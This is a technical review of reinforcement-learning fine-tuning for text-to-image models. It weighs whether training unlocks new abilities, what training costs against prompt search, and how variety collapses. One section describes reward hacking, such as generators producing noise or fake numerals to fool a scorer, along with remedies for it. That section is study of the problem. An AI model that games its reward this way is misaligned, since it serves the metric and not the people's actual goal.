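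After training, the model usually draws spatial relations correctly on prompts where it rarely or never did before. The original model solved none of 31 relation prompts in 32 tries each, and the trained model solves them 93% of the time. For one of them, "a cup left of an umbrella", Zhang and Liu drew 128 images from the original model. Four showed the cup on the correct side, so the prompt was difficult but not impossible. All 32 images from the trained model were correct. The original model still failed on eleven relation prompts after 128 tries each, so its success rate on each is below about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The trained model solves those eleven 92% of the time.

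If training only made existing successes more frequent, prompts that started out worse should also end up worse. This happened on the other five skills, where prompts with no success in 32 tries rose to an average success rate of 31% and those with 9 to 16 successes rose to 93%. On relations, the same two groups ended at 93% and 95%. Zhang and Liu give this evidence the most weight, and it is more convincing than the count of unsolved prompts, which depends on how many times one samples each prompt.

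The original model's problem was mostly layout. When asked for "a dog right of a tie", it usually drew a dog wearing a tie. It generated 128 images for each of the 31 unsolved prompts, and 28% of them showed both objects, but only 5% of those had the correct arrangement. Of the trained model's images with both objects, 98% had the correct arrangement.

The original model never solved ten of the prompts that ask for two objects, each in a given colour. After training, the model could solve nine of them, but its average success rate across all ten was only 24%.

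### What people saw

Zhang and Liu acknowledge that the detector that graded these images had also supplied the reward during training, and that they studied only one base model and one algorithm. Bhatnagar addresses the first limitation by using human labels to evaluate the same two models on 398 new prompts.

On prompts that asked for a position, a person looking through eight images from the original model found a correct one for 52% of the prompts, while a single image from the trained model was correct for 92%. On the other prompts, about three images from the original model were enough to match one from the trained model. The labellers saw the original model's images for a prompt one after another, which may have made them more lenient. If so, the trained model's lead on positions is larger than these figures show.

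Bhatnagar also compared which prompts each model solved in up to 128 tries, with a person checking the decisive images. The trained model solved 20 prompts that the original did not, and the original solved 3 that the trained model did not. With 1,024 tries, the original model solved half of the 20. Most of the remaining 10 combined a position with unusual colours, such as "a green laptop left of a pink pizza".

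FLUX.1-dev shows a similar pattern. When a vision-language model chose the best of 16 images from the original model, the original trailed the version fine-tuned with Flow-GRPO by 29 points on prompts about positions and by 3 points on other prompts. Only automatic judges graded those images.

However, training reduces variety. Zhang and Liu found that the average visual distance between images for the same prompt fell by a third, and by almost as much among correct images alone. This could put a trained model at a disadvantage when a user generates many images. Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, report that the advantage of training can shrink or reverse when many images are sampled, because training improves typical images but can lose some of the rare excellent ones. Bhatnagar found that the trained model led by 27 points with one image and still led by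 12 with the best of 32.

### More than a uniform tilt

If a correct image has reward 1 and a wrong one 0, the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective multiplies the odds of a correct image by the same factor, exp(1/β), for every prompt. Bhatnagar estimated this factor at about six. Applying it to every prompt gives a predicted accuracy of 61.5%, but the trained model's actual accuracy was 68.0%. The estimation method accounts for roughly 1.7 points of the difference. The factor also varied far more between prompts than chance would explain, and it tended to be larger where the original model was weak.

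These results show that a single uniform re-weighting towards correct images is too simple a description of what Flow-GRPO did. They do not refute every explanation based on re-weighting, because real training only approximates the exact solution and the GenEval reward gives partial credit.

### How a success on one prompt helps another

Zhang and Liu explain the two outcomes by separating what training does within a prompt from what it does across prompts.

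For each prompt, Flow-GRPO compares the images in a group, so the model can learn only from differences among them. If the model succeeds with probability p, a group of G images contains no success with probability (1 − p)^G. For the usual group of 24, this is about 1.5% when p is 16%, but 79% when p is 1%. The network also cannot explore more on a hard prompt, because the sampler's settings fix the amount of noise at each step. Without other effects, training could at most teach the model to generate in one try an image as good as the best of G.

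Partial credit does not remove this obstacle. For a relation prompt, an image receives a reward of 0.75 if it contains both objects in the wrong arrangement, and 1/3 if one object is missing. If no image in a group has the correct arrangement, the model can therefore learn from that group to draw both objects, but not where to put them.

Across prompts, all the updates go into the same weights. Suppose the program makes an update of size η using prompt c. To a first approximation, the log-probability of a sampling path τ′ for another prompt c′ changes by

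η · ∇log p(τ′ | c′) · ∇J(c),

where the second dot is a dot product of two gradients. The change is positive if the two gradients point in similar directions. If the model fails on many prompts because it pays little attention to words like "left of", a success on one of them should push the weights in a direction that helps the others too, including those with no successes of their own.

For training to add something the original model could not produce, many prompts must share a weakness, the model must already succeed on some of them, and the training data must include enough of them. Spatial relations met all three conditions. They made up 41% of the sampled training prompts, and the original model got 16% of those images right. Black and colleagues explained their dolphin results in much the same way.

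Other results support the idea that learning transfers, though Zhang and Liu did not measure whether the gradients align. The training data contained no single-object prompts, yet accuracy on them rose from 84% to 98%. On 33 prompts where training had helped a lot, Bhatnagar let one model start an image and the other finish it. Using the trained model for only the first 8 of 40 steps kept 89% of the gain, while using it for only the last 32 kept 30%. The early steps settle the layout, so this result is consistent with training having made a general correction to how the model arranges objects.

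The transfer has limits. Flow-GRPO's training prompts specified a number for only one kind of object at a time. On prompts such as "four handbags and four bowls", people judged the trained model's image correct 18% of the time, compared with 37% for the best of 16 images from the original model.

### Practised objects first

Zhang and Liu trained their own LoRA matrices on a single graphics processor to see when each kind of gain appears. They trained on 60 of GenEval's 80 object classes and tested on the other 20.

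The first run covered all skills and used 14,000 images. Accuracy on official prompts not used in training rose from 51% to 56%, a smaller gain than from taking one extra sample from the original model. Nearly all of the gain was on prompts the original model could already solve.

The second run trained only on relations. The table shows success rates for prompts with two practised objects and for prompts with two unseen ones. The "unsolved" columns cover prompts that the original model failed to solve in 32 tries.

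| Training images | Practised objects, all | Practised objects, unsolved | Unseen objects, all | Unseen objects, unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| 26,000 | 24% | 3% | 25% | 4% |
| 44,000 | 30% | 14% | 25% | 6% |
| 64,000 | 40% | 23% | 31% | 9% |
| 78,000 | 53% | 45% | 40% | 14% |
| 95,000 | 54% | 41% | 42% | 13% |

Sharpening came first, for both practised and unpractised objects. Unlocking followed after about 44,000 images and was much faster for practised objects. Practice on the exact prompt made no visible difference. Prompts with two practised objects reached 53% after 78,000 images, whether or not the prompt had occurred in training. The model seems to have learned relations partly object by object, rather than as a single rule about the word "left".

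These results come from one training run, and the "unsolved" columns cover only 13 and 17 prompts. The run also stopped far short of the public model, which trained on all 80 classes and solves the same two groups of unsolved prompts 94% and 78% of the time. The gap might close with more training. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) offers some support for this. It used a different generator and algorithm but the same 60–20 split, and accuracy on positions rose from 32% to 71% for objects absent from training. But that comparison used only single-image scores, so it cannot distinguish unlocking from sharpening.

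### The purple bear

Training left some failures unchanged. For "a purple bear", the original model drew a purple toy on every seed. GenEval's detector classified the toy as a teddy bear, a separate category, and marked all 128 images wrong. The Flow-GRPO model kept drawing toys and also scored zero.

Liu and colleagues had released another version, trained without the KL penalty. It drew a purple animal, and all 32 of its images passed. The images for "a brown orange" changed in a similar way, from an orange-coloured fruit to a dried slice. Zhang and Liu conclude that the penalty had preserved the original interpretation. Success on other prompts does not lead the model to reinterpret "bear", and the penalty discourages the change.

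Whether this counts as a new ability is debatable. A purple toy bear is a reasonable answer to the prompt, and every image passed when Zhang and Liu set the detector to look for a teddy bear. Training without the penalty taught the model to produce images that this particular detector accepts.

The version without the penalty also got worse in other ways. All its images had the same pale background, and different seeds gave nearly identical compositions. It did clearly worse than the original model on ten prompts, while the version with the penalty did so on one. For "a white sandwich", the original model succeeded 9 times in 32, the version with the penalty 27 times, and the version without it once. On Bhatnagar's prompts, the version without the penalty was right 58% of the time, about ten points less than the version with it, and it was no better at positions. The two versions may also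 differ in other ways, such as the length of training, but nothing here suggests that removing the penalty generally extends what a model can do.

### Spelling out longer strings

Zhang and Liu repeated the analysis for a model that Liu and colleagues had trained to render text. Each of the 200 test prompts asked for a quoted string, and an image counted as correct if text-recognition software could read the whole string. Training raised the success rate from 19% to 64%, a rate the original model matched when it generated 12 images per prompt.

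By their rule this skill is mixed, because pass@32, the share of strings rendered correctly at least once in 32 tries, also rose, from 79% to 97%. The trained model rendered 37 of the 42 strings that the original model had never got right. "Unlock Secrets", for example, went from 0 to 28 correct images. Pass@32 rose by 11 points for strings of up to 13 characters and by 26 points for those of 17 or more, which the original model had failed on more often.

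### Would rewriting the prompts have helped?

All these comparisons kept the wording of the prompt fixed. If the original model could draw the cup and the umbrella correctly from a different description, training would have taught the model to connect the words "left of" with a layout it could already produce. Zhang and Liu did not test rewritten prompts.

The closest evidence is in *RePrompt*, where Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to reason about a scene and then write a more detailed prompt for it. They tested this rewriter on Stable Diffusion 3, a close relative of the model in Zhang and Liu's study. On GenEval's position prompts, the score rose from 0.22 to 0.48 when GPT-4 rewrote the prompts and to 0.59 with the trained rewriter. On FLUX, it rose from 0.18 to 0.51 with GPT-4 and to 0.62 with the trained rewriter.

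Better wording can therefore fix many spatial errors without changing the generator. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium starts from almost the same score, 0.23 under GenEval's official rule, and Flow-GRPO raises it to 0.96, so training still seems much more effective when only one image is drawn. Drawing several images from a rewritten prompt could narrow the gap. If every prompt succeeded 59% of the time, at least one of four images would be correct 97% of the time. That figure is an upper limit, because some prompts probably fail much more often than others.

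The rewriter's advantage may also be specific to GenEval, since Wu and colleagues built their training prompts from GenEval's templates. On the spatial part of T2I-CompBench, which uses other prompts, their method raised Stable Diffusion 3's score only from 0.28 to 0.33. Flow-GRPO's gain on the newer version of that benchmark was about five times as large. But training has a similar weakness, because the GenEval scores of trained models fell when Wang and colleagues reworded the prompts. They reported only overall scores, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from relations.

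The missing experiment would take little compute. Someone could rewrite the 31 relation prompts that the original model never solved, have that model generate 32 images from each new version, and count how many prompts it now solves. Each success would show that the original model could already produce such a picture without training.

### The same dispute about language models

Researchers have argued over the same question for language models since 2025. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up when both had many attempts. They concluded that training mostly favours solutions that the original model could already find. A few weeks later, the ProRL paper reported that models trained for longer could solve problems that the original model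 could not.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still described the question as debated. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) presents strong evidence for the first view. It distinguishes between finishing an answer within the length limit, getting it right more reliably, and solving problems that were out of reach. Across twenty training recipes, most of the gain was in reliability, and the average gain in reach was only 0.003. On 40 problems examined more closely, the trained models used steps the original models already had. But the original model had solved each of those problems at least once, so this second test could hardly have detected a gain in reach.

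*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that if strategies are specialised strongly enough, for example because each works only on its own prompts, any update that raises pass@1 lowers the success rate on some prompt. Having a single best strategy for each prompt is not enough specialisation to guarantee this conflict, and a strategy that dominates the others removes it. The Flow-GRPO model seems closer to the case with a dominant strategy, since only one of the 553 GenEval prompts became clearly worse.

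On the other side, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can build new abilities out of smaller ones. If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in a thousand tries. If practice on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it will solve the whole problem about 35% of the time. The original model could already get each step right some of the time, but few people would have sampled it enough to find the full solution. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that a model needs some outside structure before it can learn from problems it never solves, because failed attempts alone contain no solution to reinforce.

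*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) finds that training on a task's reward gives larger and more stable gains than making a model favour outputs that were already likely. This shows that the reward supplies useful information. The paper is still hard to place in this dispute, because a reward can supply useful information while only making successes the model could already produce more frequent.

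Zhang and Liu suggest that both camps may be right about different skills, since a benchmark average can hide unlocking in one skill if training sharpens the rest. Their explanation for images does not apply unchanged to language models. A language model's weights determine how varied its attempts are, so training can make it explore more widely on a hard problem, whereas Flow-GRPO's noise stays fixed.

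## What does each approach cost when sampling is slow?

Reward fine-tuning usually requires generating and scoring far more images than a prompt search does, even though its supporters offer it as a way to avoid slow prompt searches.

### Counting pictures

A search that tries W wordings with S seeds each, at t seconds per picture, takes

W · S · t

seconds, plus the time for scoring and for any language model that writes the prompts. It needs several seeds because a single picture is weak evidence about a wording. The wolf pictures of Black and colleagues varied by about 0.2 in aesthetic score, so even an average over 16 pictures has a standard error of about 0.05.

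At the reported four seconds per picture on an A100, a search over 100 wordings with 16 seeds each would draw 1,600 pictures and take 6,400 seconds, or 1.8 hours. That is a long wait for someone at a screen. Drawing two pictures for every wording and then 14 more for only the best ten would reduce the search to 340 pictures and about 23 minutes.

At the same speed of four seconds per picture, a training run that draws 50,000 pictures, as in DDPO, takes 200,000 seconds, or 56 hours, not counting gradient computation. A slow sampler therefore adds many more hours to training than to the search. The extra time is worthwhile only if people use the trained model a lot.

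Best-of-8 draws seven extra pictures for every one it delivers, which takes 28 seconds. After about 7,100 delivered pictures, those extra seconds add up to 200,000, and the training run has repaid its sampling time. In general, a run that draws M pictures breaks even with best-of-N after

M · t / ((N − 1) · t) = M / (N − 1)

delivered pictures. The time per picture cancels. A sampler that is ten times slower makes both approaches ten times slower and leaves the break-even point where it was.

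| Pictures drawn per delivered picture | Break-even for a run of 8,000 pictures | Break-even for a run of 50,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,700 | 16,700 |
| 8 | 1,100 | 7,100 |
| 31 | 270 | 1,700 |
| 128 | 60 | 390 |

By Zhang and Liu's measurements, the row for 4 pictures fits single objects and the row for 31 fits GenEval as a whole. For spatial relations, even the row for 128 understates the case for training. The break-even point therefore depends heavily on how badly the original model does at the task, but not on the speed of the sampler.

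The time per picture also cancels when training is compared with a prompt search. If every new prompt needs its own search of 1,600 pictures, the searches match the training run's 50,000 pictures after about 31 prompts. If a designer wants thousands of pictures from one prompt, a single search is enough, and after about 230 pictures it requires less sampling than best-of-8. A search saves even more sampling if it finds a template that works for many subjects, like the oil-painting phrase that Clark and colleagues used for all 45 animals.

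### What training runs have taken

The table shows published figures for four training runs. In the last one, Hu, Mehra and Mussmann (2026, *SPROUT*) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on GenEval's checks with a method that, like Flow-GRPO, compares pictures within a group.

| Run | Pictures drawn | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | 50,000 | v4-64 TPU pod | about 4 hours |
| DRaFT, small runs | 8,000 | 4 TPU v4 chips | about 1.5 hours |
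| DRaFT, large runs | 160,000 | 16 TPU v4 chips | about 8 hours |
| Group comparison on GenEval | 19,200 | one older graphics processor | about 17 hours |

TPUs are Google's processors for machine learning. The "64" in v4-64 is normally the number of cores, with two per chip, so DDPO used about 9 chip-seconds per picture and DRaFT about 3. Much of the difference is probably because DDPO computes gradients at all fifty sampling steps, while the less compute-intensive versions of DRaFT compute them at only a few.

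Taken at face value, DRaFT's 200-fold speed advantage over DDPO on the aesthetic score would cut the pictures needed for training from 50,000 to 250. Training would then break even with best-of-8 after 36 delivered pictures. However, DRaFT requires a differentiable reward.

In the runs by Hu and colleagues, generating and scoring pictures took 56% of the time, and computing the update and saving the model took the rest. If DDPO's sampling had the same share, its break-even point against best-of-8 would rise from 7,100 pictures to about 12,800. But these runs used only 10 sampling steps for the training pictures and 50 for the test pictures. If training had also used 50 steps and the update had taken the same time, generation could have taken up to 86% of the total. Developers can therefore reduce the time a slow sampler adds to training by using rougher pictures, as long as the reward still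 ranks them sensibly.

Newer runs are often much larger. According to *OP-GRPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), Flow-GRPO and similar methods often need thousands of GPU-hours, a large part of them for sampling. If sampling a picture takes four seconds, a run of 2,000 GPU-hours would break even with best-of-8 only after about 257,000 delivered pictures.

### Getting more out of each training picture

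Because sampling is slow, researchers have looked for ways to waste fewer training pictures. Pictures are wasted when all those for a prompt score the same, but the program can normally detect this only after drawing them. SPROUT tries to predict a prompt's usefulness from its text. After each round, it records the size of the gradient that each prompt's pictures produced and fits a simple regression to predict this size from the prompt's text. It then applies the regression to all 50,000 training prompts and favours those with high predictions in the next round. This adds 5 to 7% to the time per round.

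SPROUT needed only 44% as many training rounds as random selection to reach random selection's final GenEval score. The reduction in rounds ranged from a factor of 1.17 to 2.55 across the three repetitions. With either twice as many prompts per round or twice as much training time, SPROUT still had an advantage on average, but it was no longer statistically clear.

*OP-GRPO* describes a way to reuse good pictures instead of discarding them after one update. The program stores the best sampling path for a prompt. When the prompt comes up again, the stored path takes the place of one new picture in the group. The weights have changed in the meantime, so the program multiplies the path's contribution by

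∏ₜ p_now(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) / p_then(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c),

the ratio of the path's probability under the weights at the start of the current update to its probability under the weights that produced it. The usual clipping still limits how far the update itself can go. When the researchers instead put the correction inside the clipped ratio, clipping removed over 40% of the stored samples, compared with 11.8% for their version. They also leave out the last sampling steps, where the bell curves become so narrow that small changes in the weights make the ratio enormous or tiny.

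The method matched Flow-GRPO's final results in about 34% of the training steps, averaged over image and video tasks. It replaces only one picture in some groups, so it hardly reduces the sampling in each step. Most of the reduction in total sampling must come from faster learning, perhaps because a stored success gives the model something to learn from on prompts where new attempts nearly always fail.

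These savings apply only to training, so they lower the break-even point. A run that needs a third as many pictures breaks even after a third as many deliveries.

### What prompt searches have taken

Prompt searches differ by a factor of more than 200 in how many pictures they draw per prompt. RATTPO, the method of Kim and colleagues, tries 160 wordings for each user prompt and scores each on ten pictures, so it can draw up to 1,600. It uses the same ten seeds for every wording, so that a lucky seed doesn't favour one of them, and then reports results on ten other seeds. Gan and colleagues draw one picture for the original prompt and one after each of five revisions, six in all. With only one picture per wording, their search is much more exposed to luck. A training run that draws 50,000 pictures uses as many as this six-picture search would use on more than 8,000 prompts.

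A trained rewriter needs no search for each new prompt, but it has to be trained first. Promptist took 80 days on a V100, or 1,920 GPU-hours, which is over a hundred times as long as one of the small GenEval runs on hardware of the same generation. Leaving the image model unchanged therefore doesn't always save compute. The two had different goals, though, so this comparison doesn't show that rewriters generally take more compute to train.

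Gan's group also suggests saving time by searching for prompts with a fast generator and then using them on a slow one. Their prompts usually carry over between models, though their main example is less useful here because the prompts come from DALL·E 3, the slower model.

### Equal budgets and equal results

A break-even calculation makes sense only if both approaches produce equally good pictures, and the small GenEval runs give reason to doubt that they do. After 17 hours of training, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had improved from 0.426 to 0.470 with random prompt selection and to 0.483 with SPROUT. In Guimarães and Perona's experiments, the same base model went from 0.434 to 0.542 when ImageReward picked the best of four pictures. The settings were not identical, and longer training would probably have helped. Still, the model trained on 19,200 pictures scored lower than the base model did with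 three extra pictures per prompt.

Published comparisons also omit different parts of the computation. Kim's group gives all the searching methods the same 160 prompts, but for Promptist it counts only the 16 rewrites Promptist chooses from and excludes Promptist's 80 days of training. Clark's group reports no search computation for its prompt template, and it includes best-of-16 in a comparison of preference scores without accounting for the computation used to get them. GEPA's rollout counts omit some language-model calls.

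None of these experiments compares prompt search, best-of-N and weight training on the same image generator with the same total processor time. That comparison would have to count the time spent on sampling, scoring, gradients and language-model calls, then compare the pictures after each method had delivered 10, 1,000 and 100,000 of them. The ranking could easily differ at each point.

### Waiting time and few-step samplers

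For someone waiting for a picture, total computing time matters less than the wait after the request. A fine-tuned model still delivers its picture in the usual four seconds because the 56 hours of training happened beforehand. This is an advantage when sampling is slow, but a template or a trained rewriter has it too. Best-of-8 can also finish in about four seconds, plus scoring time, if eight processors run in parallel. Prompt search is harder to speed up this way because each round depends on the last. At this speed, RATTPO's 20 rounds would take at least 80 seconds with any number of processors.

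Distilled models shorten the wait much more, because they are trained to produce in one or a few steps roughly what another model produces in dozens. Kim's group used SDXL-Turbo, which needs one step, and repeated some tests with FLUX.1-schnell, which needs four. Both ran without classifier-free guidance, so each step took a single network evaluation.

If a hundred evaluations take four seconds, one takes about 0.04 seconds. At that speed, a one-step model would draw the 1,600 pictures in the earlier example in about a minute. SDXL-Turbo would take longer because its network is larger than that of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Someone rewording a prompt by hand would see each result almost at once, and best-of-8 would take a third of a second. The sampling for a 50,000-picture training run would also shrink, to about 33 minutes, so the break-even number of pictures would stay the same.

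A faster sampler does not shorten every part of a prompt search. RATTPO makes about 40 calls to a language model one after another, since nearly every round needs one call to guess what raises the reward and another to write prompts. At three seconds per call, these would take two minutes, longer than drawing all the pictures. With a one-step generator, a faster language model may therefore speed up a prompt search more than a faster sampler would.

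Some applications leave no time to search among samples. According to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, diffusion models that control robots often need 5 to 100 network evaluations per action, which can already be too slow for real-time control. Drawing eight candidate actions would take even longer unless they were generated in parallel, so improving the model beforehand is more attractive.

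### Video and expensive rewards

Video makes every approach slower. If a clip takes four minutes to generate, a search over 1,600 clips would take 107 hours on one processor, and a training run with 50,000 clips would take 139 days. The break-even point against best-of-8 is still about 7,100 clips, but very few individual users will make that many. They would do better by rewriting the prompt a few times or choosing the best of four clips, which takes 16 minutes. A company that serves millions of clips would pass the break-even point quickly, and it can spread the training over many processors.

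Sometimes the reward is the slow part. Black and colleagues plotted their results against the number of scored pictures because, they wrote, scoring becomes the limiting factor in many practical applications. Even their own reward based on picture descriptions needed a separate machine with eight A100s to run LLaVA. If scoring one output takes s seconds and the trained model's outputs need no scoring, training breaks even with best-of-N after

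M · (t + s) / ((N − 1) · t + N · s)

outputs. When s is very large, this approaches M/N, or 6,250 outputs in the example, so an expensive reward on its own moves the break-even point only slightly.

When the reward comes from laboratory tests, the sampler's speed hardly matters. A chemist usually wants only a handful of good molecules and will test the final candidates anyway, so the time and money required depend on the number of measurements and rounds. If each round of tests took two weeks, SEIKO's four rounds on fluorescent proteins would take eight weeks, while a method with 20 rounds would take 40. In the meantime, the generator could produce millions of candidates for a learned reward model to rank.

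Human judgement takes effort too, and nobody would rate 1,600 pictures to improve a single prompt. For its experiments on personal taste, Kim's group therefore replaced each user with a model given eight pairs of pictures, with the user's preferred picture marked in each. After the user makes those eight choices, scoring takes only computation, so a search or a training run can use as many scores as needed, but it optimises the model's estimate of the user's taste.

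## Does a reward state the goal better than a prompt?

Comparing the resources used by training and searching makes sense only if a higher reward means a better picture. Sometimes the reward rises while the pictures get worse, which researchers call reward hacking. Under the strict definition in *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a reward is hackable if a model that maximises it can do worse on the true goal than the original model.

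### High scores for the wrong pictures

When Black and colleagues kept training a model to produce images with large file sizes, it stopped drawing animals and produced noise. Noise is about the hardest thing to compress, so it earned a high reward. The developers also wanted an animal in the picture, but the reward measured only file size. Clark and colleagues optimized their own version of this reward too far and got pictures full of harsh texture, including one of an octopus with more than eight arms.

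Black's group also trained on prompts of the form "n animals", with the vision-language model LLaVA as the judge. One resulting picture shows eight turtles below the words "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA accepted such writing as the requested number, so the image model learned to write something like the number instead of drawing that many animals. Here the prompt stated the goal precisely, unlike the reward. GenEval's detector made the opposite mistake when it rejected the purple bears.

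When a reward imitates human taste, its failures are harder to notice. After training on preference scores, Clark's model sometimes drew detailed pictures even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. The raters probably liked detail in most of the pictures they compared, and a reward model can learn that detail is good without learning when people don't want it. Training that taste into the weights affects every picture the model draws, not just those where a user adds "highly detailed" to the prompt.

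Maximising a score can also overshoot the goal. Clark's group used an object detector to reward strawberries in pictures of "a bowl of fruit", and the bowls filled with more strawberries as training went on. Someone who asks for strawberries usually has some amount in mind, but a sum of detection scores has no such limit. The same detector worked well for removing people from pictures of a farmers' market, perhaps because that goal is met once no people are left.

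### Penalties, stopping early and smaller changes

A developer can look for reward hacking by checking a score not used in training. Black's group did this with the four prompts from DPOK, training on ImageReward and checking the LAION aesthetic score. For "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score had begun to fall by the time 25,000 images had been scored.

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the decline. Black and colleagues did this because they lacked a general way to prevent it. They cite *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 paper on language models by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, as suggesting that a KL penalty may work no better in practice than stopping early.

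Clark's group compared three remedies: early stopping, a KL penalty, and scaling down the LoRA matrices after training. They trained on one preference score, HPSv2, and tested on another, PickScore. Scaling down the matrices worked best. It also lets a developer try many scales on one trained model, whereas each strength of the KL penalty needs its own training run. However, their penalty covered only the last sampling step, so the result may not hold for penalties that cover every step, as in Flow-GRPO.

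None of the three directly rewards variety. Clark's group tried to prevent the collapse to near-identical pictures by adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to the aesthetic predictor. The pictures still collapsed, even when dropout switched off 95% of the units it applied to. One likely reason is that dropout makes the scores noisier but leaves the same pictures ahead on average. The group also tried a bonus for differences between pictures in the same batch. Giving this bonus a large weight increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score and made the pictures too stylised.

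### Why variety disappears

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe the loss of variety with a simple equation. Suppose the model's pictures for a prompt fall into several kinds, where kind k has share w_k and average reward r_k. If r̄ is the average over all pictures, training changes the shares roughly according to

dw_k/dt = w_k · (r_k − r̄).

If drawings and photographs start at 50% each and drawings score 0.1 higher, the odds of a drawing grow as exp(0.1·t), reaching about 2.7 to 1 at t = 10 and 100 to 1 at t = 46. A reward difference too small for anyone to care about can therefore eliminate the photographs if training goes on long enough.

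Researchers disagree about what causes the loss of variety. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats it as a form of reward hacking caused by biases in the reward model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, argue that even a perfect reward would not prevent it, because the objective favours a single best picture. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) likewise describes a feedback loop in which common outcomes receive more of the training signal and become even more common. It proposes sampling outcomes in proportion to their reward.

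The two explanations are compatible. Maximising an average of separate scores explains why the model converges on one kind of picture, and the reward model's biases influence which kind. A better reward model would improve that kind of picture but would not make the model keep producing the others.

In theory, a KL penalty preserves variety, because its exact solution keeps every kind of picture that the original model produces. In practice, it has two weaknesses. According to *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, training computes the penalty only on pictures the current model generates, so once a kind of picture stops appearing, the penalty does nothing to restore it. *DiverseGRPO* points out that the penalty is also weakest in the early steps of generation, which affect variety most. The penalty divides the difference between the current and original models by the variance of the noise at each step,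 and that variance is largest in the early steps. In the paper's measurements, the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in variety.

### Rewarding unusual pictures

For each prompt, DiverseGRPO sorts the pictures into groups of similar pictures and gives each picture a reward bonus proportional to √(N/n_k), where N is the total number of pictures and n_k is the size of the picture's group. If 20 of 24 pictures look alike and the other four form a second group, each of the four gets a bonus about 2.2 times as large as each of the 20. DiverseGRPO also replaces the KL penalty with one that is not divided by the variance and covers only the first four steps.

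Compared with Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty, this method increased a measure of visual variety by 14% to 19% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev, at about the same quality. These figures do not measure how much the method improves on an ordinary penalty.

GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the most suspicious pictures, around 10% of them. To measure how suspicious a picture is, GARDO takes the share of the batch that the picture beats on the training reward and subtracts the average share it beats on two other reward models, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor. A picture that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 30% and 40% on the others gets 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60.

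Whenever the model has drifted far enough from the reference used for the penalty, the method also makes the current version the new reference. Finally, it multiplies a picture's advantage by the distance to its nearest neighbour in the group, but only if the advantage is positive, so a bad picture gains nothing from being unusual.

He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval's checks for 2,000 steps. They did not use HPSv3, a preference model, in the training.

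| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GRPO, KL penalty on all pictures | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO kept nearly all of the quality and increased variety. An ordinary penalty also protected both, but learning was slower. Flow-GRPO with a penalty eventually reached 0.95 too, so much of GARDO's benefit is speed. One disadvantage of moving the reference point is that the original model no longer limits the total drift.

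The KL penalty can also restrict what the model learns. He and colleagues trained a model on prompts with one to nine objects and tested it on prompts with ten. The original model drew ten objects correctly 1% of the time. Training raised this to 9% with a strong KL penalty, 28% without a penalty and 38% with GARDO.

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* introduces DRIFT, which changes training in three ways. It generates twice as many pictures as it needs and keeps the half that lie closest together, so that outliers have less influence. It also adds random noise to the prompt's vectors and gives a bonus to pictures that differ from the rest of their group. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on PickScore, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

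| Training | PickScore, rescaled | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.647 |
| GRPO | 0.74 | 0.376 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.74 | 0.401 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.86 | 0.440 |
| GARDO | 0.85 | 0.444 |
| DRIFT | 0.91 | 0.469 |

DRIFT did best, but it recovered only about a third of the variety that GRPO had lost. The first column reports PickScore, which was also the training reward, so we cannot tell from it whether the pictures improved or the model exploited PickScore more. With HPSv2 as the reward, GARDO and DiverseGRPO scored below plain GRPO on one of the four measures of variety.

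GARDO's results look much better in its own paper, perhaps because the rewards differ. GenEval checks objects but not style, so many kinds of picture can get full marks. A preference model ranks styles against each other, which leaves less room for variety.

A developer also has to anticipate which kinds of sameness matter. Liu and colleagues' survey of GRPO methods describes DisCo, which compares all the faces in a picture of several people and penalises close resemblances. Someone had to notice that the people looked alike before this penalty could be designed.

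### Ranking pictures instead of scoring them

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trace reward hacking to the way GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. Four pictures with scores of 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.33 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as if their scores were 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the small differences come from noise or bias in the reward model, training still amplifies them.

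In Pref-GRPO, a vision-language model compares each prompt's pictures in pairs, and a picture's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. With eight pictures per prompt, there are 28 pairs. Wang's group argues that choosing the better of two similar pictures is easier than scoring each accurately, and that people also judge pictures by comparing them.

The Pref-GRPO paper tested FLUX.1-dev on UniGenBench, its own benchmark of how well pictures follow prompts. The original model scored 61.3. Training on HPSv2 lowered the score to 58.8 and made the pictures oversaturated. Training on scores that another model gave to individual pictures raised it to 63.6 but made the pictures unnaturally dark. Training with Pref-GRPO raised it to 69.5 without either fault. Pref-GRPO also did best on the older T2I-CompBench, though by a smaller margin. It scored 51.9, compared with 48.2 for the original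 model and 50.2 for the best competing method.

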